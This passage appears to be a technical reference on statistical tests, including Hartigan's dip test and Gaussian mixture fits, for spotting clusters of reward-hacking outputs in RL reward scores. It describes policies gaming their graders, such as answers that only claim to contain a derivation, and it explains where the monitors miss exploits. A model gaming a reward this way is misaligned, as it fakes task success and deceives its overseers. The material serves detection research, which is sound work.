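# Statistical tests for separated high-score clusters in reward model score distributions

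## How an exploit shows up in a distribution of scores

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The scores come from a *grader*, which is either a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or a second language model acting as a judge. Graders have flaws, and the model in training may produce outputs that score highly because of a flaw rather than because they do the task. Training then reinforces those outputs as it would any other high-scoring output.

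At first, only a few outputs exploit a flaw in the reward model. Their scores may form a small, separate group well above the rest. Statistical tests for separated high-score clusters are meant to detect this group from the scores alone, before the exploit spreads to most outputs. They include tests for more than one peak, fits of two overlapping populations, and estimates of how quickly extreme values become rarer. These tests take little extra computation because training already produces the scores.

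### Training against a grader

The model in training is the *policy*. At each step the training program draws a batch of prompts, has the policy write several outputs to each, and passes every output to the grader, which returns a number. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, so each step produced 512 scores. The update then compares the 16 outputs to the same question with one another. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, each output receives an *advantage*:

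advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one probability.

This arithmetic gives a large advantage to rare outputs with unusually high scores. Suppose that fifteen outputs have scores spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the sixteenth scores 4. The advantage of the sixteenth is about 2.7, while an output that scores 0 gets about −0.2. Training therefore strongly reinforces an exploit that appears once in a group. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study based on 325 training runs on coding tasks, reports that a policy that hardly exploits its grader at first may still discover an exploit during training and amplify it rapidly.

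Developers usually want the policy to improve without drifting too far from the model they started with. Many training objectives therefore subtract a penalty, in a form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give as standard for training on human feedback:

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one samples many outputs from the policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

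The penalty is often weak. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained only the drift since the last replacement. *GrepSeek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, switches the penalty off. Comparing scores over a whole run requires a fixed baseline, so *reference policy* here means the model before reinforcement learning, whichever model the penalty uses. The *reference scores* are the grader's scores on the reference policy's outputs.

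### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the grader's scores while the quality they should measure stays flat or falls. It happens because the policy has learned to produce some feature that the grader rewards but that doesn't affect whether the task was done well.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models on science questions with a judge that gave each answer a score of at most 1 based on a rubric of weighted criteria. One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution under a constraint. An answer consisting only of claims that it contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria scored 1.000. An answer with explicit formulas, from a differently trained model, scored 0.648. By step 600, keyword matching flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of the first model's outputs. The same judge then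 regraded the flagged outputs with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone, and the mean score over all outputs fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

DeepSeek saw a similar divergence with a helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used such preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

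### The scores as a mixture

Take all the scores from training step t, and let Fₜ(s) be the probability that a score is at or below the value s. If some outputs exploit a flaw and the others do not, this distribution is a mixture:

Fₜ(s) = (1 − ε)F₀(s) + εH(s)

F₀ is the distribution of scores for ordinary outputs, which exploit no flaw. H is the distribution of scores for outputs that do exploit the flaw. When H lies mostly above F₀, these outputs form an *exploit cluster*. The *exploit share* ε is the fraction of outputs that belong to the cluster, and it changes during training. Someone monitoring the run sees only the pooled scores on the left of the equation. They can estimate F₀ from the reference scores, but the estimate is reliable only while ordinary outputs keep scoring as they did before training.

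The same formula is used in fields far from language models. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) uses it to describe the general problem of detecting a sparse mixture. In one standard version, most of the data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rare part follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean.

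### A running example with 512 scores

A running example with fixed numbers lets us compare very different tests. Each step yields 512 independent scores. Ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and exploit scores follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. All figures for this example are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in a training run.

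Real score distributions are messier. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports the scores that several reward models give to every possible one-token answer to a prompt. The distributions are all right-skewed, with most answers scoring low and a few scoring far higher, even though no policy was being trained to produce them. A rubric score like the one in the Boltzmann case is also capped at 1, so exploits pile up there instead of separating from the other scores.

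At an exploit share of 1%, about five of the 512 outputs are exploits, and the mean score rises from 0 to 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The standard error of the mean, the typical chance difference between an average of 512 scores and its true value, is 1/√512, or about 0.044. Because the rise is smaller than the standard error, a developer watching the curve of average reward can't distinguish it from chance variation.

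| Situation | Mean score | Rise in standard errors | Expected number of scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Every ordinary score 0.04 higher | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Exploit share 1% | 0.04 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Exploit share 5% | 0.20 | 4.5 | 22 |
| Exploit share 50% | 2.00 | 45 | 216 |

The last column shows why the shape of the distribution matters. A small general improvement and a 1% exploit share produce the same mean, but the exploit multiplies the number of scores above 3 by about seven, while the general improvement barely changes it.

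Assuming independence understates how much the average varies, because outputs to the same prompt tend to have similar scores. If 30% of the variance lay between prompts, the standard error for 32 prompts with 16 outputs each would be about 0.10. Larger batches reduce the standard error. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time before dividing them into batches of 512, and the mean of 8,192 independent scores has a standard error of only 0.011, so a rise of 0.04 would stand out. But developers expect the average reward to rise, so a rise alone gives them no reason to suspect an exploit.

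A weak KL penalty would not stop the exploit from spreading either. If the reference policy produces it in 0.01% of outputs and training raises that to 1%, with nothing else changed, the average score rises by about 0.04. The KL divergence is about 0.036, so at DeepSeek's β of 0.001 the penalty is less than 0.00004.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its production models to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward favored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs to the same problem. Users and staff noticed the habit; no spike in a training metric had pointed to its cause. Tests for separated clusters can miss this kind of flaw, because a slight preference spread over many outputs need not create a separate group of high scores.

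### What a test decides

A statistical test starts with a *null hypothesis*, a default explanation that we reject only if there is strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that no exploit is present, or ε = 0. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) describes the same hypothesis in the early detection of disease outbreaks, where the test is also used to decide whether a small affected group exists.

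The *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis holds. In the running example, suppose a batch has a mean of 0.04 and the true mean without exploits is known to be 0. Chance alone would produce a mean at least that high in about 18% of batches, so the p-value is 0.18, and the evidence is too weak to act on.

A monitor raises an alarm when a test's p-value falls below a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, a test on the mean fires whenever the average of the 512 scores exceeds 0.073. The *false-alarm rate* is how often the test fires when no exploit is present, here 5%. This rate is per test, and the rate per training run is higher because a run has hundreds or thousands of steps. *Power* is how often the test fires when an exploit is present, and it depends on the exploit share. At a share of 1%, the test on the mean has a power of about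 25%, so it misses the exploit in about three batches out of four. Raising the p-value cutoff increases both power and the false-alarm rate, so one test is better than another only if it has more power at the same false-alarm rate.

In a training run, the timing of an alarm also matters. *Lead time* is the number of steps between an alarm and some later event, most often the *onset* of reward hacking, which studies define differently. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require both the gap between a flawed and a clean score and the frequency of the exploit among high-scoring outputs to pass a threshold together. Across the twelve pairs of thresholds they tried, the onset in one run ranged from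 step 301 to step 443. An alarm at step 350 in that run would be 93 steps early for the latest onset and 49 steps late for the earliest.

### High scores that are not exploits

Real improvement also raises scores, which is a problem for every test based on them. Wang, Hao and colleagues write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise, but a training log holds only the sum. In their experiments, they isolate the bias by planting a known one in the judge and scoring each output with and without it, which is impossible for a flaw that nobody has found yet. In the running example, a uniform improvement was easy to tell from an exploit, but real improvement need not be uniform. A policy that has just learned to solve one type of problem will produce a group of suddenly higher scores on those prompts.

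Scores can also form two groups without any exploit. On problems with checkable answers, correct outputs may form a high group and incorrect outputs a low one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) relies on this when it fits two normal distributions to reward-model scores and takes the upper one to be the correct answers. A test for separated clusters would flag the same group as suspicious.

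High scores alone therefore cannot show that an output is an exploit, and scores from a second judge do not fully settle the question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family, but cautions that the stronger one "is not ground truth". A second judge that works from the same criteria may share the first judge's blind spot. In a medical training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a panel of frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when asked about overall quality without the rubric.

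Someone has to read the flagged outputs, even when the flag is based on the text itself. In a second run, Wang, Shi and colleagues flagged answers with at least five bullet points opening with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide", because the policy had begun to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer. They note that the rule also catches sound procedural advice. Reading is more important when the flag is based on a score, which gives no information about content. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises engineers to track score distributions together with individual examples that combine an unusually high reward with weak independent validation. This can take little work. In the running example, at an exploit share of 1%, about five outputs per step score above 3, and about four of them are exploits.

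## Testing whether training scores have more than one peak

If exploits form a separate group of high scores, a histogram of the scores may show a second peak to the right of the main one. A distribution with one peak is *unimodal*, and a test of unimodality takes a single peak as its null hypothesis. Such a test needs no reference scores and makes no assumption about the shape of either group, so a developer can add it to a training run with a few lines of code. The open-source reinforcement learning monitor rlwatch includes such a test.

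### The alarm in rlwatch

The documentation page *Reward hacking proxy* describes how the rlwatch library collects the scores of individual outputs in a buffer of up to 200 and runs Hartigan's dip test on them. The library warns when the p-value falls below 0.05. If the training program passes only the standard deviation of the scores, the dip test does not run, but a separate variance check runs in either case.

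By default, the alarm ignores the first 50 steps. rlwatch's *Detectors* describes two more limits. The same alarm can't repeat at the same severity within 100 steps, and a run can produce at most 50 alerts. These two limits reduce the number of messages the developer gets, but they don't prevent a false first alarm.

The documentation describes the variance check as the main signal and the dip test as a complement. Unless the developer has installed the package that contains the real test, the library uses a simplified approximation that the documentation calls "unreliable for borderline cases". The launch post for version 0.3.0 of rlwatch still listed integrating the real test as a plan for version 0.4. The post's two demonstrations, a synthetic training record and a small GPT-2 run, both trigger an alarm for a policy that has begun to repeat itself, so neither shows how well the dip rule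 finds exploits.

### The dip statistic

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far a sample is from having a single peak. They work with the cumulative distribution Fₙ(s), the fraction of the n scores at or below s. Plotted, it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The *dip* is the largest vertical gap between this staircase and the unimodal cumulative distribution G that comes closest to it:

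dip = minimum over unimodal G of ( maximum over s of |Fₙ(s) − G(s)| )

The cumulative curve of a unimodal distribution gets steeper up to the peak, as scores become more frequent. After the peak, it flattens. A second peak makes the curve steepen again, which cannot happen in a unimodal distribution.

MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015) shows how to find the closest curve on one side of the peak. To the right of the peak, a string pulled tight over the top of the staircase traces the lowest curve that never gets steeper and never passes below the staircase. If the widest gap between the string and the staircase is 0.04, lowering the string by 0.02 leaves an error of at most 0.02 in either direction, and no other curve of the required shape does better. To the left of the peak, the same procedure works with a string stretched underneath.

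The position of the peak is unknown, so the algorithm has to search for it. The code in ClustPy, an open-source clustering library, proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the scores and treat their whole range as the interval that may contain the peak.
2. Within this interval, stretch one string under the staircase and another over it.
3. Find where the two strings are farthest apart, and narrow the interval to the stretch around that place.
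4. To the left of the new interval, measure how far the data depart from the lower string. To the right, measure how far they depart from the upper string. Keep the largest departure found so far.
5. Repeat until the interval stops shrinking or the strings are closer together than the largest departure. Half of that departure is the dip.

The dip of a sample without ties is at least 1/(2n), or about 0.001 for 512 scores. The dip of any sample is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the scores equal one number and half equal another.

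### Calibration against the uniform distribution

Calculating a p-value requires knowing how large the dip tends to be under the null hypothesis, which covers every distribution with one peak. The dip's typical size varies among these distributions, so Hartigan and Hartigan chose one as the reference, the uniform distribution, which is flat and therefore only just unimodal. They describe it as the least favorable case for large samples, meaning the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from one with several peaks. The MIT handout treats that claim as a conjecture.

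The p-value is the probability that a uniform sample of the same size has a dip at least as large as the observed one. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* gives an example in which 63 ratings of the faculty in statistics departments have a dip of 0.0595. About 8.7% of uniform samples of that size have a dip at least that large, so the test does not reject a single peak at the 5% level.

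Software usually looks up these probabilities in a table. MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012) explains that the standard table comes from 1,000,001 simulated samples of each size, compared with 9,999 for the table in the 1985 paper. PyPI's *diptest*, the Python version of the test, uses a table of this kind by default. The copy in ClustPy puts the 5% critical value, the dip above which the test fires, at 0.0368 for 200 scores and 0.0237 for 500. Interpolation gives 0.0235 for the 512 scores of the running example. A formula in MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015), fitted to large samples, gives the same figure:

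critical value ≈ (0.5459 − 0.3381/√n) / √n

Because the uniform distribution is such a hard case, the test rarely gives a false alarm on bell-shaped data. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, ran it on 280,000 samples from a single normal distribution. With a cutoff of 0.05, it gave false alarms on 0.3% of samples with 20 to 50 values and on practically none of the larger ones. For ordinary scores like those in the running example, the false-alarm rate per test is therefore far below the nominal 5%.

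The dip test's drawback is its low power. The manual for the R version, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), includes an example with two normal groups of 50 values each, three standard deviations apart. According to a comment in the example, the result is usually not significant.

### The smallest exploit the test can find

The definition of the dip limits what the test can detect. This limit and the figures that follow from it are calculations for this reference, not published results.

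If the ordinary scores have a single peak and a share ε of the outputs are exploits, the dip of the score distribution is at most about ε/2. We can show this by replacing the exploit scores with an equal share of scores spread evenly over a very wide range centered on the ordinary ones. The new distribution is unimodal because a flat layer adds no peak. About half of the layer lies to the left of the real scores, so it adds about ε/2 to the cumulative distribution everywhere near them. The exploit cluster adds between 0 and ε, so the two cumulative distributions differ by at most about ε/2, and the dip can't be larger than that difference.

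This holds wherever the cluster lies and whatever its shape. With 512 scores, the true dip can reach the critical value of 0.0235 only if at least 4.7% of outputs, or about 24, are exploits. With a buffer of 200 scores, the share must be at least 7.4%, or about 15 outputs. A single batch can exceed the critical value by chance at a smaller share, but a developer can't rely on that.

Only a tight cluster far above the other scores comes close to this limit. In the running example, the exploit scores are as spread out as the ordinary ones and overlap with them slightly, which makes the dip much smaller:

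| Exploit share | Expected exploits among 512 | Peaks | Upper limit on the dip | True dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 5% | 26 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 51 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 102 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 30% | 154 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| 35% | 179 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.024 |

The true dip passes 0.0235 when exploits make up about 34% of outputs. With 200 scores, the critical value is 0.0368, and the true dip passes it at about 44%. Sampling variation will set off some alarms earlier, but in this example rlwatch's rule would usually not trigger until exploits made up a large minority of outputs.

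### A shoulder instead of a peak

At an exploit share of 1%, the dip in the table is exactly zero because the exploits do not form a peak at all. The density of the scores in the running example is

f(s) = (1 − ε)φ(s) + εφ(s − 4)

where φ is the density of the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A peak or a valley requires a slope of zero. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

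(1 − ε)/ε = ((4 − s)/s) × e^(4s − 8)

Beyond the main peak, the right-hand side reaches a maximum of 73.3 at s = 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73. A second peak exists only if the left-hand side is smaller than this maximum, which requires an exploit share above 1/74.3, or 1.35% (about seven outputs in a batch of 512).

At a share of 1%, the left-hand side is 99, so the density keeps falling after the main peak. It falls very slowly around the exploit scores, from 0.0044 at a score of 3.5 to 0.0041 at a score of 4. Without exploits, it would fall from 0.0009 to 0.0001 over the same range. Statisticians call this nearly level stretch a shoulder. A distribution with a shoulder still has one peak, so the null hypothesis is true and no test of unimodality can find the exploit, however many scores are tested.

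At a share of 5%, the left-hand side is 19, and the density has two peaks, with a valley at a score of about 3.02 and the second peak at about 3.97. The second peak is only 23% higher than the valley and about a nineteenth as high as the main peak, so the dip is still tiny.

The share of exploits needed for a second peak depends strongly on the distance between the groups. If exploits scored 3 on average instead of 4, their share would have to exceed 19% to form a second peak. If they averaged 5, about 0.02% would be enough, but only a very large sample would reveal such a small peak.

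### What larger samples change

A developer could pool the scores from many steps. For large samples, the critical value is roughly 0.55/√n, so halving it takes four times as many scores. In the running example, the critical value falls to the true dip at about 50,000 scores for a 10% share. A 5% share requires about 1.1 million scores, or more than 2,000 steps, and the share would have to stay the same throughout. Yet even at a 5% share, anyone who knows the distribution of ordinary scores can spot the excess of scores above 3 in a single batch. The dip test needs far more scores because it doesn't use this knowledge and checks only for a valley between peaks.

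The dependence on sample size also makes dips hard to compare. A dip of 0.03 is unremarkable for 200 scores and strong evidence of a second peak for 2,000. Di Martino and colleagues therefore put the dip on a common scale:

Z-Dip = (dip − mean dip of uniform samples of that size) / standard deviation of those dips

The mean and standard deviation come from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sizes. A single threshold of 1.85 then reproduces the usual test at the 5% level almost exactly. The two rules disagreed in only 110 of 1,120,000 simulated samples. The measure is convenient for monitoring because a monitor can plot one curve even when the number of scores per step changes, but it has no more power than the original test.

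Di Martino and colleagues also warn that with very large samples the dip test rejects a single peak because of trivial irregularities, such as a slight skew. But their simulations don't show this for data with one peak. The test rejected a single peak for practically none of the normal samples with more than 1,000 values. Their example is instead a distribution with a small but real second peak, which the test misses with 1,000 values and detects with 100,000. They consider this detection a distortion because such a peak doesn't matter in most fields.

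The proposed remedy is to compute the Z-Dip on many random subsets and average the results. With 30 subsets of 100 values, the average hardly changes as the full sample grows from 150 to 72,000 values. Averaging over subsets would be a poor choice for detecting exploits, however. If exploits make up 1% of the scores, a subset of 100 contains only one on average, and the small second peak that the averaging suppresses may be what the developer is looking for.

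### Ties and rounded scores

The critical values apply to scores that vary continuously. A language model acting as a judge often gives whole numbers, so many outputs receive the same score. The MIT handout proves that the dip of any sample is at least half the share of its second most common value. If a judge scores from 1 to 10 and the second most common score goes to 20% of outputs, the dip is at least 0.10, more than four times the critical value for 512 scores. The test will therefore reject a single peak at every training step with scores like these, whether or not an exploit is present.

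Much finer rounding can have the same effect. If the grader in the running example rounded ordinary scores to the nearest 0.2, the two most common values would each account for about 8% of outputs. The dip would be about 0.039 or more, enough to set off the alarm even with no exploits. With 512 scores, the alarm goes off whenever the second most common value occurs more than 24 times.

A simple remedy is *jittering*, which adds a small random number to each score before the test. For whole-number scores, the random number should be uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. A narrower range would leave gaps between the scores, making each score a separate peak. With the full range, the distribution is step-shaped and has one peak whenever the frequencies of the original scores rise to a single maximum and then fall.

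Jittering makes the p-value depend on the random numbers, so a borderline batch may trigger an alarm on one draw and not on the next. Averaging the dip over several draws makes the result steadier, but the average no longer has the tabulated distribution. Jittering also can't restore differences that the judge rounded away, so an exploit that raises the score by less than one point may go undetected.

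Jittering also does not correct for a judge that gives certain scores disproportionately often. Suppose a judge gives 30% of outputs an 8, 5% a 9 and 20% a 10, and gives each score below 8 less often than the one above it. After jittering, the true dip is still about 0.038, above the critical value. The second peak is a real feature of the scores, but it may reflect only how rarely the judge gives a 9.

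### Easy and hard prompts in one batch

Prompts of different difficulty can also create peaks. Suppose a batch has 16 easy prompts and 16 hard ones, with 16 outputs each. If outputs for the easy prompts score 4 points higher on average and each group has a standard deviation of 1, the pooled scores have two equal peaks and a dip statistic of about 0.046. That is almost twice the critical value, so the test would flag nearly every such batch even though no output exploits the reward model.

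False alarms can occur even when difficulty varies smoothly from prompt to prompt. In the extreme case, all 16 outputs to a prompt get almost the same score, so a batch contains only 32 independent values, and chance gaps between them look like valleys. For 30 independent values, the table in ClustPy gives a critical value of 0.088, and 99% of uniform samples have a dip above 0.039. A monitor that treats the batch as 512 independent scores uses a threshold of 0.0235, so it raises a false alarm almost every time. A buffer of 200 scores makes this worse if the scores arrive prompt by prompt, because it covers only 12 or 13 prompts.

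Subtracting each prompt's mean score from the scores of its outputs (centering) removes differences in average difficulty between prompts but leaves a lone exploit visible. If the exploit scores 4 and the other 15 outputs for the same prompt average 0, the prompt's mean is 0.25, so centering moves the exploit to 3.75 and the others to an average of −0.25.

Centering hides the exploit more as it spreads. If all 16 outputs to a prompt use it, their mean rises to 4, and centering moves the whole group back to 0, where it looks ordinary. An exploit that works on only one type of prompt can therefore appear in every output to those prompts without showing up in the centered scores. Subtracting the reference policy's mean for the same prompt instead would keep the exploit visible, but the developer would first have to generate and score reference outputs for every prompt.

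Using GRPO's advantages as the centered scores causes another problem, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. The lone exploit raises that standard deviation from about 1 to 1.37, so the division shrinks the exploit's distance from the average of the other scores from 4 to 2.9. The ordinary scores for most other prompts keep a standard deviation of about 1, so the exploit stands out less from the batch and a second peak is less likely to form.

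Centering also doesn't remove the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect outputs to the same prompt. If the policy solves many of the problems in about half of its attempts, the dip test can still give a significant result when there is no exploit.

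## Fitting two groups to reward scores

The dip test assumes nothing about the shape of either group, and in the running example it usually misses an exploit until about a third of the outputs use it. Earlier detection is possible if we assume that ordinary scores and exploit scores each follow a normal distribution. A program can then search for the pair of normal distributions that best fits a batch of scores, a model called a *Gaussian mixture*. This model can pick out a group that forms only a shoulder, because it doesn't need a valley between two peaks. Fitting it also estimates the share of outputs in each group and each group's mean and standard deviation, which the dip test doesn't do.

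### How the fit works

The model has five unknowns: the share ε of outputs in the upper group, and a mean and a standard deviation for each group. The *likelihood* of a set of values is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed scores under those values. The best fit is the set with the highest likelihood. No formula gives it directly, because nobody knows which score came from which group. *Expectation–maximization* (EM) gets around this by alternating between guessing the groups and re-estimating their properties:

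1. Choose starting values for the share, the means and the standard deviations.
2. For each score s, calculate the probability p that it came from the upper group. This is the upper group's density at s times ε, divided by the total density of the mixture at s.
3. Set the new share to the average of these probabilities. Set the upper group's mean and standard deviation to those of all the scores weighted by p, and the lower group's to those of all the scores weighted by 1 − p.
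4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Programs therefore run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

In the running example with an exploit share of 1%, a fit that recovered the true values would give an output with a score of 2 a 1% probability of belonging to the upper group. That probability would rise to 36% at a score of 3, 50% at about 3.15, and 97% at 4. In an average batch, four or five outputs score above 3.15, and about nine in ten of them are exploits.

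### Stopping best-of-N sampling early

Yano and colleagues fit Gaussian mixtures to reward-model scores in a study of *best-of-N sampling*, rather than to monitor training. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N outputs for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model unchanged, but like training it selects for high scores, so it also favors outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. On some problems, the chance of returning a correct answer rises with N and then falls.

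The fall can happen even if correct answers score higher on average. The highest of n scores from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). As n grows, the standard deviation matters more and more. If incorrect answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, their best score eventually overtakes the best score among the correct answers. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of samples at which this happens:

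n* = exp[(μ_h − μ_l)² / (2(σ_l − σ_h)²)]

Here h is the group with the higher mean and l is the group with the lower mean. The formula leaves out the groups' shares, which Yano and colleagues found made very little difference to accuracy.

A new question has no labels showing which outputs are correct, so the program fits a two-group mixture to the scores so far and treats the high group as the correct answers. Sampling stops once the program has drawn at least 32 outputs, the low group has the larger standard deviation, and n* is no larger than the number already drawn. The minimum is needed because the approximation for the maximum is unreliable in small samples.

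The published averages for correct and incorrect answers show how widely n* can vary. On grade-school math problems (the GSM8K benchmark) answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one reward model gave correct answers a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 1.9, and incorrect ones a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 5.3. The standard deviations are 1.38 and 2.30, so

n* = exp[3.1² / (2 × 0.92²)] ≈ 280

With the averages for RAMO, another reward model, n* is about 22, so the rule would stop at the minimum of 32. With the averages for a third reward model on harder problems, from the MATH benchmark, n* is about 25,000, and sampling would run to the end of any ordinary budget. These three values come from dataset averages, but the rule fits each question separately. Because the formula squares the gap between the means and then takes an exponential, small errors in the fit can change n* a lot. Overestimating the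 gap in the first example by 10% would raise n* from 280 to about 910.

The experiments cover 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answers it, with 10,000 responses for each pair. The problems come from two mathematics benchmarks, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. Six reward models scored the responses: four from the Skywork series, RAMO, and one released with the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each sample size, Yano and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets and averaged the accuracy. The appendix gives figures for four reward models, shown here for a budget of 8,192 samples:

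| Reward model | Hacking problems, 32 samples | Hacking problems, full budget | Hacking problems, with stopping rule | All problems, full budget | All problems, with stopping rule | Sampling saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 27.9% |
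| RewardBench 2 model | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32.0% |

On the problems where reward hacking occurs, the rule roughly doubled the accuracy at the full budget for three of the four reward models. It recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the extra samples. A fixed limit of 32 samples would have done better on these problems, but it would have lowered accuracy over all problems by three to six percentage points. With RAMO, where hacking is particularly common, the rule also beat ordinary best-of-N on the hacking problems and saved computation. The rule did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy rises steadily with N, because stopping early can't help there.

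The rule depends on correct answers forming the high group. Yano and colleagues checked this against the true labels and found that incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11.11% of cases. Most of these cases are harmless because the standard deviations keep the rule from triggering a stop. The harmful combination, in which incorrect answers have both the higher mean and the smaller spread, occurred in 1.39% of cases. The combination the rule is meant for occurred in 70.76%.

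An exploit alarm that treats the high group as suspect would mostly flag correct answers on these problems. It would also miss many of the incorrect answers that best-of-N sampling selects, since these come from the upper end of the wide low group. In the example with n* of 280, suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and both groups' scores are normally distributed. Correct answers are then about three times as common as incorrect ones at a score of 8, but incorrect answers are more than twice as common at a score of 10. This kind of flaw produces no exploit cluster that a mixture fit could find, so detecting it requires studying the upper tail.

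### Two groups in the scores of ordinary models

Two-peaked scores also appear before any reinforcement learning. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, used three reward models to score independent responses to the same prompt. Under all three, the scores consistently formed two groups, which Faria and Smith describe as normal distributions with different means and variances. Their published histograms show nine randomly chosen GSM8K problems with 1,024 responses each. The responses came from a version of the Tülu 3 model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Faria and Smith judged the shape by eye and from two-group fits, and report no formal test against a single group.

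They suspect the cause is how developers train reward models. The common Bradley–Terry objective uses pairs of responses and raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, which may push responses into two clusters. On math problems, the two clusters could also be correct and incorrect answers, as Yano and colleagues assume. Either way, the model that wrote the responses had never trained against the reward model, so such training can't have produced the second cluster.

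A second group therefore shows only that the grader separates the outputs into two kinds, not why it does. A developer needs more information to tell an exploit from a correct answer, and can get some of it by tracking how the fit changes during training.

The most obvious quantity to follow is the weight of the upper group, but its growth is weak evidence. Faria and Smith derive what happens to a two-group mixture when a policy reaches the best possible trade-off between the reward and a KL penalty with coefficient β. Each group's mean rises by its variance divided by β, and the standard deviations stay the same. If the groups have equal variances, the ratio of the upper group's weight to the lower group's grows by a factor of

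exp[(μ_h − μ_l) / β]

With means 4 points apart and a β of 2, that factor is about 7.4. A group of correct answers would grow from 30% of outputs to 76%, and an exploit would grow from 0.1% to 0.7%. Successful training enlarges any high-scoring group, so an alarm based on growth alone would fire whenever the policy learned to solve more problems.

A group's starting weight and position are more informative. If the policy could already solve some problems before training, the group of correct answers is present from the first step, and further learning mostly moves outputs into it. An exploit that was very rare at first appears later as a new group. That group may also score above the correct answers, in which case the batch contains three groups and a two-group fit will merge two of them. Neither sign is conclusive, because a policy can acquire a new skill halfway through training, and an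 exploit may earn the same score as a good answer, especially if the grader has a maximum score.

When a program can check the answers, the developer can compare the upper group's weight with the share of correct outputs. If the upper group holds 60% of the outputs but only 40% are correct, the grader is giving the remaining 20% high scores for something other than correctness. For open-ended tasks, someone has to read samples from the group, and the probabilities from step 2 of the fit show which to read first.

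Tracking a group across steps also requires matching it to the same group in the previous fit, because EM doesn't keep group labels consistent between fits. Starting each fit from the previous step's parameter estimates helps, but it may also keep the fit near an old solution after the scores have changed.

The number of outputs per prompt also limits this method. Faria and Smith had 1,024 scores for each prompt, and Yano and colleagues had at least 32. DeepSeek's training used 16, which is too few to estimate five unknowns reliably. A monitor would have to pool scores from many prompts, and differences in difficulty between prompts could then cause false alarms, as they do with the dip test.

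### Testing one group against two

A program told to fit two groups will always return two. Deciding whether the second is real requires comparing the two-group fit with a single normal distribution. The usual measure is the likelihood-ratio statistic:

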